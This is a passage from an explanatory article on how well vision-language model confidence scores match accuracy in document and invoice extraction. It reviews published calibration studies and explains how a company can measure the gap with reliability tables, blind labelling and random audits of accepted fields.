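Another problem with verbalized confidence is that the model need not base the number on the work it has just written. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined this with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open-weight VLM, which described an image, reasoned about it, gave an answer and then stated a confidence from 0 to 10. They also tested VL-Calibration-4B, a version of the same model trained further to make its stated confidence match its accuracy. It gives separate scores for what it saw and how it reasoned.

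In their first test, the team replaced one part of the model's written work with a different version and kept everything else the same. If confidence depended on that part, the probabilities of the possible scores should have shifted. The team measured the shift on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 and treated 0.1 or less as almost no change. The table gives the share of cases within that limit on four sets of mathematics questions about images.

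| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | About 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

So in most cases, either model would have stated nearly the same confidence for a different answer. The paper calls confidence "largely trajectory-independent", meaning that it depends little on the model's written work. That claim is too strong for the reasoning part of Qwen3-VL-4B's work, since replacing the reasoning noticeably changed the confidence in about four out of five cases.

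In the second test, the team hid 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the written work from the model before it stated its confidence, but left the image and question visible. Confidence fell modestly as the hidden share rose to 75%, then went back up when all the work was hidden. Training rarely if ever includes such an input, so the rise may be partly an artefact. Even so, a score based mainly on the written work should have changed much more when that work was hidden.

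The third test looked for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck" in the models' reasoning. At least one appeared in 22.5% of Qwen3-VL-4B's outputs and 57.2% of VL-Calibration-4B's. The team measured confidence just before each phrase and again at the end of the sentence. Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL-4B and 49.0% for VL-Calibration-4B, and neither model showed a consistent drop. An extractor might therefore write that it needs to recheck a total and still return a confidence of 0.95.

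A larger comparison over ten sets of questions suggests that calibration training can make this worse. Before the training, the 4B model's confidence was on average 0.043 higher when it could see its own work than when it could not. After the training, it was 0.012 lower. For the 8B model, the difference went from 0.079 higher to 0.018 lower. Yang and colleagues also gave the models work containing a single planted error, such as one false number in the description of the image. Averaged over the three parts, a planted error reduced the 8B model's confidence by 0.084 before the training and by only 0.065 after it. Errors in the description had the least effect, and a misread digit on an invoice would be an error of this kind.

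But the same training made the scores far more useful for review. For the 4B model, average ECE fell from 0.432 to 0.116, and AUROC rose from 0.537, barely better than chance, to 0.764. This is probably because the trained model estimates from the image and question how often it succeeds on similar cases. On invoices, such a score might be low for a creased photograph but stay high when the model makes a mistake on a clean page. It is unclear whether this happens in practice, because most test questions were mathematical and the models were small. The only model outside the Qwen3-VL family, InternVL3.5-8B, is built on a Qwen3 language model, so it is not a fully independent check.

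### A score for the wrong event

When a page is easy to read, the text a model is most likely to generate usually matches what is printed, but the model can still generate fluent text from patterns in its training data if the page provides little information.

Suppose a stamp covers the payment terms on an invoice. The model writes "30 days" with a probability of 0.95 because most invoices in its training data use those terms. If 95% of the company's invoices with hidden terms allow 30 days, the score is calibrated even though the model couldn't read the terms. But if one supplier always allows 45 days, the model will be wrong on every one of that supplier's stamped invoices and still score each at 0.95.

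An invoice number has no such pattern to guess from. If four digits are hidden, a guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, but a model can still write four plausible digits. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model, for Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, so comparing repeated runs would have revealed that it was guessing.

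Partly legible pages may cause the same problem. Du and colleagues (2026), cited by Yang and colleagues, found that VLM confidence is insensitive to degraded images. If this also holds for document extraction, a blurred amount could get about the same score as a sharp one.

The output schema can also introduce errors. Suppose an invoice has no purchase order number, but the schema requires one and does not allow an empty value. Without this rule, the model would give a probability of 0.90 to "null", the JSON value for missing data, and 0.06 to a number beginning with "4". Software that enforces the schema removes "null" from the options. If it then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, the probability of "4" rises from 0.06 to 0.60 (0.06 ÷ 0.10). Later digits may score even higher because the model is then continuing a number it has already started. The resulting score is conditional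 on the invoice having a purchase order number, so it has the same flaw as the mail-sorting classifier's score for a passport.

A required confidence field also makes the model write a number. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Structured Output Confidence Score*, a user whose schema asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 reported that the model sometimes returned 100 when the input was gibberish. This is one person's account, but it shows that a completed confidence field does not guarantee that the input contained anything meaningful to assess.

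### Changes in the documents

The share of correct answers at a given score can also change after a company has measured it. In the first section's example, half of the 1,000 fields scored at 0.95 came from digital PDFs, where 95% were correct, and half came from phone photographs, where 79% were correct. If suppliers start sending more photographs, until these make up 80% of the fields with that score, accuracy at 0.95 falls from 87% to about 82%, even though the extractor reads each kind of document as well as before.

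The extractor may also receive images unlike any in its training data. Training adjusts the scores to fit the training examples, and the loss does not control how confident the model will be on very different images. Nakkiran and colleagues' prediction that base models will be calibrated also applies only to data similar to the training data.

Minderer and colleagues added blur, pixelation, compression damage and other faults to test photographs at five levels of severity. As the damage increased, the classifiers generally made more errors and their calibration got worse, even after the team had corrected the scores on undamaged images with temperature scaling, a simple form of recalibration. A company that tunes its scores on clean scans could see the same decline when creased receipts arrive. Vision Transformers and larger models deteriorated more slowly, so the choice of extractor may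 affect how quickly calibration worsens.

### What more data or larger models could change

More training data should reduce the overconfidence that comes from memorizing examples, but it does not always do so. Minderer and colleagues compared two versions of an image classifier, one pretrained on 1.3 million images and the other on 300 million. After temperature scaling, both had an ECE of 0.0185. Across that family of classifiers, more data improved accuracy but did not consistently improve calibration.

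The evidence on model size is also mixed. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on answers it gave an average probability of 0.96, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right only 55% of the time on answers with a similar probability. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but size is unlikely to be the only difference between the two models. Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration in very small base models, so scale is not always necessary. The training objective, which only the developer can change, may matter more for commercial models.

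More training data or a larger model doesn't change what a token probability measures, which is the chance of generating a particular string. A larger extractor may read more of a creased page and make fewer mistakes, which would narrow the gap between its scores and its accuracy. But no model can read digits that a stamp covers completely or find a purchase order number that was never printed, though the company can change the schema to allow an empty value for the missing number. Larger models may also be more accurate on unfamiliar documents, but no training set includes every layout that suppliers will use next year, so a score that was accurate when the company set its threshold can still become inaccurate.

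## How large is the gap in published tests?

In published tests, the ECE of vision models ranges from about 0.02 to more than 0.6, which means the average gap between score and accuracy ranges from about 2 to more than 60 percentage points. Most of the models are overconfident, but some are underconfident. The tests use different models, tasks and images, and few use documents.

### Damaged invoices

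The test closest to the invoice example is ConfBench, which *Can You Trust the Confidence?* (2026) presents as the first benchmark built to check calibration in document extraction. Most document benchmarks consist mainly of clean pages, on which models make too few errors to show whether low scores go with low accuracy. The ConfBench team therefore used 20 degradation pipelines to add simulated faults such as stains, folds and bad photocopies, producing 1,346 document variants. The team ran seven VLMs on them, four proprietary and three open-weight, and evaluated more than 70,000 field values.

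Calibration ranged "from near-perfect to severely overconfident", depending on the model. Within Anthropic's Claude family, more capable models had better confidence scores, but across families the number of parameters was a poor predictor of score quality. Scores were more accurate when a model received OCR text along with the page image.

The team compared three ways of turning token log-probabilities into a field score. Using the first token alone consistently worked better than using the mean over all tokens or the margin, which is usually the gap between the two most likely tokens. This is surprising because the first token of an amount may determine only its leading digit. A possible explanation is that the model selects among candidate values at the first token and then mostly copies the selected value, so averaging dilutes the one informative probability.

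One ConfBench invoice has a gross total of 15185.0 and a net amount due of 12907.25. If a model splits numbers into groups of three digits, these amounts start with different tokens, "151" and "129", so any doubt about which amount to return affects the first token's probability. If the model generates one digit at a time, both amounts start with "1", and the first token's probability doesn't reflect that doubt. The result may therefore not hold for every extractor.

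ConfBench is also less varied than its 1,346 variants suggest. According to its data card, *FCC Invoices Verified Augmented* (Islam, Rostami and colleagues, 2026), they all come from 75 invoices for broadcast advertising. The card lists up to 18 damaged versions of each invoice, not 20, which would give at most 1,350 variants, close to the published total. A model that mistakes the gross total for the net amount on one invoice may repeat the mistake on all 18 versions, so these versions provide much less evidence than 18 separate invoices would. Software produced all the damage, and the models may perform differently on real phone photographs.

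### Stated confidence often stays near 90%

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested verbalized confidence on a wide range of questions about images and videos. Each model reasoned step by step, then gave an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The table shows results for six of the models on MMMU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and on MathVista and MathVision, which cover visual mathematics. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

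| Model | MMMU-Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7%, 0.047 | 50.0%, 0.242 | 56.0%, 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 68.7%, 0.174 | 48.5%, 0.388 | 52.4%, 0.327 |
| o1 | 70.4%, 0.245 | 46.7%, 0.474 | 51.0%, 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0%, 0.321 | 47.9%, 0.485 | 43.0%, 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8%, 0.392 | 49.9%, 0.466 | 40.8%, 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.7%, 0.496 | 45.5%, 0.418 | 24.9%, 0.660 |

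Adding a model's accuracy and ECE gives a reasonable estimate of its average confidence in these tests. The sum equals average confidence if the model is overconfident in every bin and is otherwise an upper limit, and most of these models were overconfident across a wide range of scores. For GPT-4.1, the sum is 96% or 97% on all three sets in the table and on three further sets of video questions. Its accuracy on those six sets ranged from 41% to 75%, so its stated confidence apparently hardly changed between sets where it was usually right and sets where it was usually wrong.

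The result is similar for medical images. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) asked five open-weight VLMs to rate their own answers from 0 to 100 on three sets of medical image questions. Average accuracy was 61%, 47% and 40%, and the ECE of the ratings was 0.301, 0.391 and 0.468. By the same arithmetic, average confidence was at most about 91%, 86% and 86%.

If a model states nearly the same confidence every time, its ECE mainly reflects how difficult the task is. But difficulty does not explain all the variation in ECE. In the main comparison by Xuan and colleagues, every model got between 43% and 50% of the MathVista questions right, yet ECE ranged from 0.242 for o3 to 0.485 for GPT-4.1. The accuracy and ECE figures also imply that o3 stated lower confidence on the set where it was less accurate, averaging at most 67% on MathVision compared with between 69%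 and 78% on MMMU-Pro.

The team attributes the better calibration of o3 and o4-mini to training that lets them use images during their reasoning. This is hard to confirm because both are closed OpenAI models and may differ from the others in many ways. Models with this ability can also still be poorly calibrated. o4-mini had an ECE of 0.069 on short factual questions about images, but 0.388 on MathVista.

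Changing the prompt made less difference than changing the model. Xuan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL 72B to describe the image and rate its confidence in the description before answering the question. On the IsoBench benchmark, this reduced ECE from 0.431 to 0.365. It also raised accuracy from 53.7% to 57.0%, which could account for about half the drop in ECE even if the model's stated confidence had stayed the same.

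### Poor images

IsoBench presents the same problem as an image or as text, for example a mathematical function as a graph or as an equation. Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an ECE of 0.431 with images and 0.200 with text, and GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.216 with images and 0.131 with text. The text versions of the mathematics problems were relatively easy for the models, so higher accuracy probably explains part of the difference. o3 instead had a lower ECE with images (0.037) than with text (0.081).

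In another test, the team put the whole MMMU-Pro question inside the image. Both accuracy and calibration got worse, even for o3 and o4-mini. A scanned invoice also has its text inside an image, whereas a digital PDF often has text that the company can pass directly to the model.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested how two small open-weight models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, handle damaged photographs. The models first identified the food in 100 photographs by choosing from four options. Ferdous then repeated the test with six kinds of damage, including blur, glare, compression and low light, at three levels of severity.

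Most of the damage had little effect. Qwen2-VL-2B was right at least 87% of the time at every level of five of the six kinds of damage. But when Ferdous reduced the brightness to 15% and added noise, the model's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. Its average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. In this one it was 0.87, which gave an ECE of 0.65. The model stated 0.90 in almost every case, so most of these answers would probably have passed a review gate at 0.85, even though 78% were wrong.

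Ferdous also recorded the mean token probability of each answer, which fell by only 0.057 in severe low light and had an ECE of 0.606. SmolVLM's token probabilities also hardly changed, although its accuracy fell from 97% to 42%. Neither score gave a clear warning, so a company that accepts phone photographs may need to check their brightness before extraction.

Both models tested have about two billion parameters and were released in 2024, so larger or newer models may respond differently. The photographs were darkened by software, and the multiple-choice format did not let the models decline to answer. Ferdous also used only one prompt to get confidence scores from Qwen2-VL-2B, so the prompt's wording may partly explain the nearly constant score of 0.90.

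### Can a badly calibrated score still find errors?

A review gate uses only the order of the scores. Ferdous's main comparison suggests that token probabilities rank answers far better than stated confidence does. On clean photographs, Qwen2-VL-2B's mean token probability had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.49 for its stated confidence.

But the clean photographs are very little evidence for this. Accuracy was 99% on about 100 images, so there was only one wrong answer. The AUROC of 0.92 means this answer had a lower token probability than about 92% of the right ones. Ferdous gives a 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.97, calculated by repeatedly resampling the results. But resampling can only reuse the same wrong answer, so the interval cannot show how much the AUROC would vary with other errors.

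Conditions with more errors give better evidence:

| Condition | Wrong answers, approx. | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strongest loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Medium low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strongest glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

In the first three rows, the 95% intervals for the two scores do not overlap, so these results still favour token probability for moderately damaged images. In severe low light, stated confidence did at least as well, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty. SmolVLM's results were weaker, with token-probability AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.96, several of which could be due to chance. It gave a readable confidence in only one of five pilot attempts.

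The advantage of token probability was also much smaller in other tests. On invoices, Kumar reports AUROCs of 0.705 for the mean token log-probability and 0.692 for stated confidence, and Jin and colleagues describe both as weak signals for field extraction. On the three sets of medical questions, Khanmohammadi and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.626 and 0.659 for the mean token log-likelihood and between 0.557 and 0.632 for the models' own ratings. Stated confidence therefore predicted errors only weakly.

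*Answer or Defer?* (2026), a paper on brain scans, reviews earlier research and notes that stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities for models trained with human feedback. The paper adds that stated confidence is still often too high and only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones.

### What a fixed threshold lets through

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested what happens when a clinic accepts every answer with a score of at least 0.8. If the scores were calibrated, at most about 20% of the accepted answers would be wrong. The scores came from two probes, small models that use a VLM's internal activations to estimate whether its answer is right. The team trained the probes on questions about everyday photographs, then applied each one to five VLMs on three medical datasets. In 12 of the 28 combinations of probe, VLM and dataset where any answers met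 the threshold, more than 20% of those answers were wrong.

The team also used labelled medical questions to look for thresholds that would guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no more than 20% of accepted answers were wrong. On SLAKE, a set of questions about X-rays and other scans, the best of nine scores allowed 11.5% of answers to be accepted when one guarantee had to cover all five VLMs. On a set of pathology questions, no score allowed any answers to be accepted. These combined figures are too pessimistic for a clinic that uses one good model. For each of the three most accurate VLMs on SLAKE, the best score allowed between 48% and 55% of answers to be accepted.

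An error rate of 20% would still be far too high for most invoice systems, and no combined guarantee was possible at 10%. The team's labels may make the models look slightly worse than they were. The team used GPT-5 mini to grade the answers, and when it disagreed with a human annotator, it had usually rejected an answer that the annotator accepted.

Some of what such a score captures may have little to do with the image. On SLAKE, a classifier given only the question text and its category data had an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.695 for the better of the two probes. The comparison favours the text classifier because only it had been trained on labelled medical questions. After training on the same labels, the probe reached 0.835. For invoices, a similar score would be low for line items and high for dates because of their usual error rates, but would contain little information about the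 particular page.

The VLMs lost 61% of their correct answers when the team replaced the images with blank ones, which shows that they used the images. But none of the trained probes gave lower scores to answers that stayed the same when the team swapped in unrelated photographs. A high score was therefore no evidence that the VLM had based its answer on the image.

### Underconfident image classifiers

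Image classifiers can also be underconfident, with scores lower than their actual accuracy. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer classifiers with three older ones on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The newer ones were more accurate but tended to be underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. Lowering ConvNeXt's scores to correct for expected overconfidence would make their calibration worse.

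Minderer and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the best classifiers of 2021 were both accurate and well calibrated. Hekler and colleagues suggested possible causes, including architecture, pretraining data and the way developers alter training images to make them more varied, but did not test them separately.

The newer classifiers' ECE fell as the team damaged the photographs more severely, because their accuracy dropped faster than their confidence and the two moved closer together. Their ECE also fell, by 0.022 to 0.037, on ImageNet-V2, a later set of photographs collected in the same way as the original. The older classifiers' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 on that set. The newer classifiers made more errors on ImageNet-V2 than on the original set, so their lower ECE did not mean their answers had become more reliable.

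The pattern did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers on four medical datasets of 780 to about 109,000 images, and the convolutional ones, including ConvNeXt, were the most accurate and best calibrated. When the team damaged the images in a dataset of skin lesion photographs, ECE rose along with the error rate for every design. The team suspects that the newer classifiers did well on damaged ImageNet photographs because of pretraining on huge numbers of similar images. A company that fine-tunes a page classifier on a few thousand scans is probably closer to the medical case.

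A large change in the type of image can produce much larger calibration errors. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs had an ECE above 0.55 on sketches of the same kinds of objects.

### Object detectors

Calibration needs a different definition for object detectors, because nobody can list every place where a detector correctly found nothing. *Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents* (2025), which includes tests of software that finds tables on a page, compares scores with precision, the share of detections that are correct:

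$$\text{D-ECE} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}\Bigl[\,\bigl|P(\hat{Y} = Y = 1 \mid \hat{P} = p) - p\bigr|\,\Bigr]$$

Here $\hat{Y} = 1$ means that the detector reported a table, $Y = 1$ means that there is one, and $\hat{P}$ is the score. If 100 detected tables have a score of 0.90 and 80 of them are real, the gap at that score is 0.10. Tables that the detector missed do not affect the result.

Some detectors are close to calibrated without any correction. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) tested six on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and found ECEs between 0.015 and 0.085. OWL-ViT, which finds objects from a text description, had the lowest ECE, and Faster R-CNN, an older design, had the highest.

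*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Three detectors from the YOLO family had the smallest gaps between confidence and accuracy. Accuracy fell by as much as 63% at night, and another detector, DETR, kept only 69% of its clear-weather accuracy on average. The bad-weather images came from a different dataset, so differences in cameras, streets or labelling may have contributed to the decline. The night images contained only 22 trucks and 57 buses, so the night results for those vehicles are uncertain.

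A detector's scores are much less useful for deciding that an area is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tested this with the detectors Faster R-CNN and CenterNet. Their scores were calibrated for single pixels but had an ECE of 0.99 for test boxes of size 1,000, because these detectors do not estimate the probability that a whole region is empty.

### Comparing results across studies

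The mix of easy and difficult cases affects every ECE in these tests. The same VLM would probably have a different ECE on mostly clean PDFs than on ConfBench's damaged invoices.

Different measures can also favour different scores. On SLAKE, one of the probes tested by Khanmohammadi and colleagues had an ECE of 0.031, the lowest they calculated for any score. At the 20% error limit, the guaranteed threshold for this probe accepted 7.6% of answers, compared with 11.5% for the mean token log-likelihood, which is not on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee depends on how few errors there are among the highest-scoring answers, whereas ECE averages over all answers.

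Label errors can also change the measured gap. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* corrected the labels of a driving dataset, and the measured accuracy of some detectors rose, presumably because the original labels omitted objects that those detectors had correctly found. The original labels for ConfBench's invoices also needed correction before use.

Labelling errors can make an invoice extractor look overconfident. Suppose 950 of 1,000 fields with a score of 0.95 are correct, but the company's labelled data has the wrong value for 30 of those 950. The company would count only 920 as correct and measure a gap of 3 percentage points, although the scores are perfectly calibrated.

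## How do you measure the gap on your own documents?

To find the error rate for its own invoices, a company has to compare a sample of its extracted fields with the pages they came from, then work out how often fields with a given score are correct. Published tests cannot give it that rate. The company should set the rules for this comparison before looking at any results.

### Deciding what counts as correct

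The first step is to define, for each type of field, when an extracted value matches the page. Jin and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC publish the rules they used. Two amounts match if they differ by no more than half a cent after software removes currency symbols and thousands separators. Two identifiers match if they are the same apart from accents, capitalization, spaces and punctuation, so "INV-1042" matches "inv 1042". Two dates match if they contain the same numbers in any order.

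Trying such rules on awkward cases can show where they are too lenient. The date rule accepts any two dates that share at least two components, so 3 April 2020 would match 3 September 2020. This tolerance helps with the many date formats in the bank's test data but would be dangerous for a payment due date. The amount rule removes parentheses, which accountants use for negative numbers, so (480.00) on a credit note would match 480.00. A company that makes payments from these fields needs stricter rules.

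The bank's team also gives its rules a version number, which matters because two measurements are comparable only if they use the same version.

The rules must also cover fields that are missing from the page. A purchase order number has five possible outcomes:

| On the page | Extractor returns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A number | The same number | Correct value |
| A number | A different number | Wrong value |
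| A number | Nothing | Missed value |
| No number | Nothing | Correct blank |
| No number | A number | Invented value |

Missed values can easily drop out of the results. The bank instructed the VLMs to omit fields that were not on the page. An omitted field has no confidence score, so a table of scores would not include it. The company has to count missed values separately.

Counting correct blanks can make an extractor look more accurate than it is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 invoices have a purchase order number. The extractor reads 150 of them correctly and leaves the field blank on 795 of the other 800 invoices. It is right on 94.5% of all invoices but on only 75% of those with a number.

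Lonkar recommends labeling absent, illegible and not-applicable fields separately instead of leaving all three empty. If a stamp covers the number, the correct label is "illegible".

### Sampling and labelling

Next, the company draws whole documents at random from recent live traffic. Hand-picked files and vendor demo files are probably cleaner than average. Documents that time out or produce broken output should stay in the sample and count as failures. Labelling whole documents is efficient because the annotator already has the page open, and it shows how often several fields fail together.

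A random sample may contain too few documents from a rare source. The company can label extra ones, but it must then weight the results by each source's share of live traffic. Suppose 20% of fields come from phone photographs and 80% from digital PDFs, and the company labels equal numbers of each. If 79% of the photograph fields and 95% of the PDF fields are correct, the unweighted accuracy is 87%, but the accuracy on live traffic is 0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 95% = 91.8%.

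The people who label the documents should not see the confidence scores, which could influence how carefully they check. Ideally they should not see the extracted values either, since it is easy to approve a plausible number that is already filled in. They type what is on the page, and software applies the matching rules. For critical fields, Lonkar recommends having two people label independently and then resolving any disagreements.

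Careful labelling can greatly change the measured error rate. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) tested a gate on receipts, with a target error rate of 10% among accepted fields. The measured rate was 9.6% using automatic labels, but 1.3% in a blind audit by three annotators. The automatic labels had marked correct values as wrong, so a company relying on them would have sent far more fields to review than necessary.

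### A worked reliability table

Suppose the company labels 1,000 fields and groups them by score. The result is a reliability table:

| Score | Fields | Mean score | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100 | 0.60 | 70 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 0.70 to 0.89 | 200 | 0.80 | 150 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| 0.90 and above | 700 | 0.97 | 609 | 0.87 | +0.10 |

A positive gap means that the scores are too high. ECE ignores the sign and weights each gap by its share of the fields:

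$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.1 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.7 \times 0.10 = 0.09$$

The calculation uses the mean score in each row. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, warns that plotting results at the middle of each bin can mislead if the scores are unevenly spread. Using the middle of the top row, 0.95, would make its gap look like 8 points instead of 10.

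For a gate at 0.90, the top row matters most because it contains every field that the gate accepts. Its mean score implies about 21 errors among the 700 fields, but there are 91. The other 300 fields go to a person whatever their scores are. If the company corrected the scores in both lower rows perfectly, ECE would fall from 0.09 to 0.07, but the gate would still accept the same 91 errors. Dividing the top row further, for example at 0.95 and 0.98, is more useful because it shows whether a higher threshold would help.

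The company should also check which gaps could be due to chance. Only the gap in the top row is clearly real. If errors are independent, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 84.5% to 89.5% in the top row, 69% to 81% in the middle row and 61% to 79% in the bottom row. The middle interval includes that row's mean score of 0.80, so its gap may be due to chance. The bottom interval narrowly excludes that row's mean score of 0.60, but it would be wider and include 0.60 if errors tend to occur in the same documents.

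The company then makes the same table for each important field type and document source. Suppose the top row contains 400 dates, of which 388 are correct, and 300 invoice totals, of which 221 are correct. The dates are 97% accurate, as their scores imply, but the totals are only 74% accurate. Almost all of the gap comes from the totals, where mistakes cost the most.

Splitting the fields by twenty types and four sources would make 80 groups, with fewer than nine fields per group in the top row. Even if every score were calibrated, about four of the 80 groups would fall outside their 95% intervals by chance. It is better to choose a few groups in advance, based on which errors would have serious consequences.

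### When ECE is misleading

ECE depends on how the analyst groups the scores. In the worked table, the two lower rows have gaps in opposite directions. Merging them gives one row of 300 fields with a mean score of 0.733, and 220 of those fields (73.3%) are correct. The merged row has no gap, so ECE falls to 0.07 even though no score has changed.

Using more bins only partly helps because each bin then has fewer examples, which makes the results noisier, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains. Bins with equal numbers of fields give less biased estimates than bins of equal width, but Lane notes that some of them may cover a wide range of scores. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) adds that no method can reliably estimate a common squared version of ECE from a finite sample without making assumptions. The problem is much smaller if an extractor uses only a few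 distinct scores, such as the level of agreement across five runs, because each score can then have its own row.

ECE also tends to be higher in small samples. Suppose an extractor's scores are all close to 0.80 and perfectly calibrated, and an analyst divides the fields into ten bins of equal size. With 100 fields, chance alone would produce an average ECE of about 0.10. With 10,000 fields, it would be about 0.01. A company that tests one extractor on 100 fields and another on 10,000 therefore cannot compare their ECEs directly.

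Opposite errors in different groups of documents can cancel out as well. Suppose 200 fields have a score of 0.80, half from each of two suppliers. The extractor gets 95 of the first supplier's fields right and 65 of the second's. Overall, 160 of 200 are correct, so the gap is zero, even though the score is 15 points too low for one supplier and 15 points too high for the other. Grouping by score can't reveal this because all the fields have the same score. Lane describes a chart that splits each bin into the two groups with the greatest difference in accuracy, but it requires information about the documents, such as the supplier or source.

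A nearly constant score can also have an ECE close to zero, like the constant score in the first section. AUROC can detect this problem, but a score with a good AUROC and a good ECE can still make a poor gate. Harikrishnan P M and colleagues report an example of this base-rate trap in their *VERDICT* tests. With the untrained VLM, the confidence estimate for evidence locations in shareholder notices had an AUROC of 0.980 and an ECE of 0.006, yet a gate at 0.50 accepted only about 1% of fields, and roughly 36% of those accepted locations were wrong. A gate at 0.80 accepted almost nothing.

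An AUROC of 0.980 means that a right location outranked 98% of the wrong ones on average. About 6,100 of the 6,229 locations were wrong, so the other 2% comes to about 122 wrong locations, which is more than the roughly 117 right ones.

After training, the VLM located 59% of fields correctly. AUROC fell to 0.636 and ECE rose to 0.210, but a gate at 0.50 now accepted 77% of fields, and 68% of the accepted locations were right. A company comparing only AUROC and ECE would have chosen the untrained VLM, even though that model left almost nothing to accept.

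The company should also measure accuracy for the same unit that its gate accepts, because good calibration on tokens does not carry over to fields or documents. If the gate accepts whole invoices, each row of the table should count invoices, and an invoice is correct only if every field the company needs is correct.

### Errors that are missing from review logs

If a company already runs a gate, its log of reviewer corrections can't replace a newly labelled sample, because the log covers only the fields that the gate sent to review. In the worked example, reviewers check the 300 fields below 0.90 and correct 80 of them. Nobody checks the other 700, so none of their 91 errors appears in the log.

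If the company counts every unreviewed field as correct, the top row appears to be 100% accurate. Its mean score of 0.97 looks slightly too low, and the company may lower the threshold when it should probably raise it. Supplier complaints reveal only some of the missed errors, because a supplier is more likely to report an underpayment than an overpayment.

The remedy is to audit a random sample of accepted fields. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which people learn whether an answer is wrong only if they check it. Its method checks every answer below the threshold and a random share of those above it, then weights each error by the inverse of the probability of checking that answer.

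Suppose the company audits 10% of accepted fields. In the worked example, it would check 70 of the 700 accepted fields and find about nine errors. Each audited field represents ten accepted fields, so the estimate is about 90 errors among all 700. Reviewers check every lower-scoring field, so the 80 errors found there need no scaling. The estimated total is about 170 errors, close to the true figure of 171. By this estimate, slightly more than half of the extractor's errors would pass the gate without an audit.

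This estimate is still rough. Nine errors in 70 fields are consistent with an error rate from about 7% to 23%, so the company would need to combine several batches to narrow that range. Software should also choose the fields at random. If reviewers pick fields that look suspicious, the weights will be wrong and the estimate will probably be too high.

Some companies may already have this data. Jin and colleagues point out that mandatory sample checks at financial institutions include automatically approved items, which provides a steady supply of labels.

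The audit can check fields with some scores more often than others. For example, the company could check 20% of accepted fields scoring below 0.95 and 5% of the rest, then count each error found as 5 or 20 errors, respectively. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tests a similar approach on 8,000 text questions and 1,000 questions with images, all with known answers. It groups a model's answers by confidence, draws samples of different sizes 5,000 times, and compares the estimated accuracy with the true accuracy. A company with a fully labelled batch could run the same simulation to choose its audit size.

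### How many accepted fields to audit

Suppose an audit finds no errors. This does not prove that the error rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate is likely to be. If the true error rate is $p$ and errors are independent, the probability of finding none in $n$ fields is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 fields and no errors, the limit is just under 1%. The approximation $3/n$ is called the rule of three. Lonkar calculates that showing an error rate below 0.1% takes a much larger audit, about 2,995 fields with no errors.

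If the audit does find errors, it needs more fields to support the same claim:

| Errors found | Fields needed to show an error rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The company has to choose the audit size in advance. If it starts with 299 fields and adds more whenever it finds an error, it gives itself several chances to pass, and its confidence in the result is below 95%.

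A good gate can also fail a small audit. If the true error rate is 0.5%, which is half the limit, a 300-field audit has only about a 22% chance of finding no errors. An audit of 773 fields that allows up to three errors would pass the same gate about 46% of the time. Finding one error in 300 fields therefore does not show that the error rate is above 1%.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but a bad scan can spoil several fields on one invoice. Statisticians account for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a standard approximation from Kish's work on surveys in 1965:

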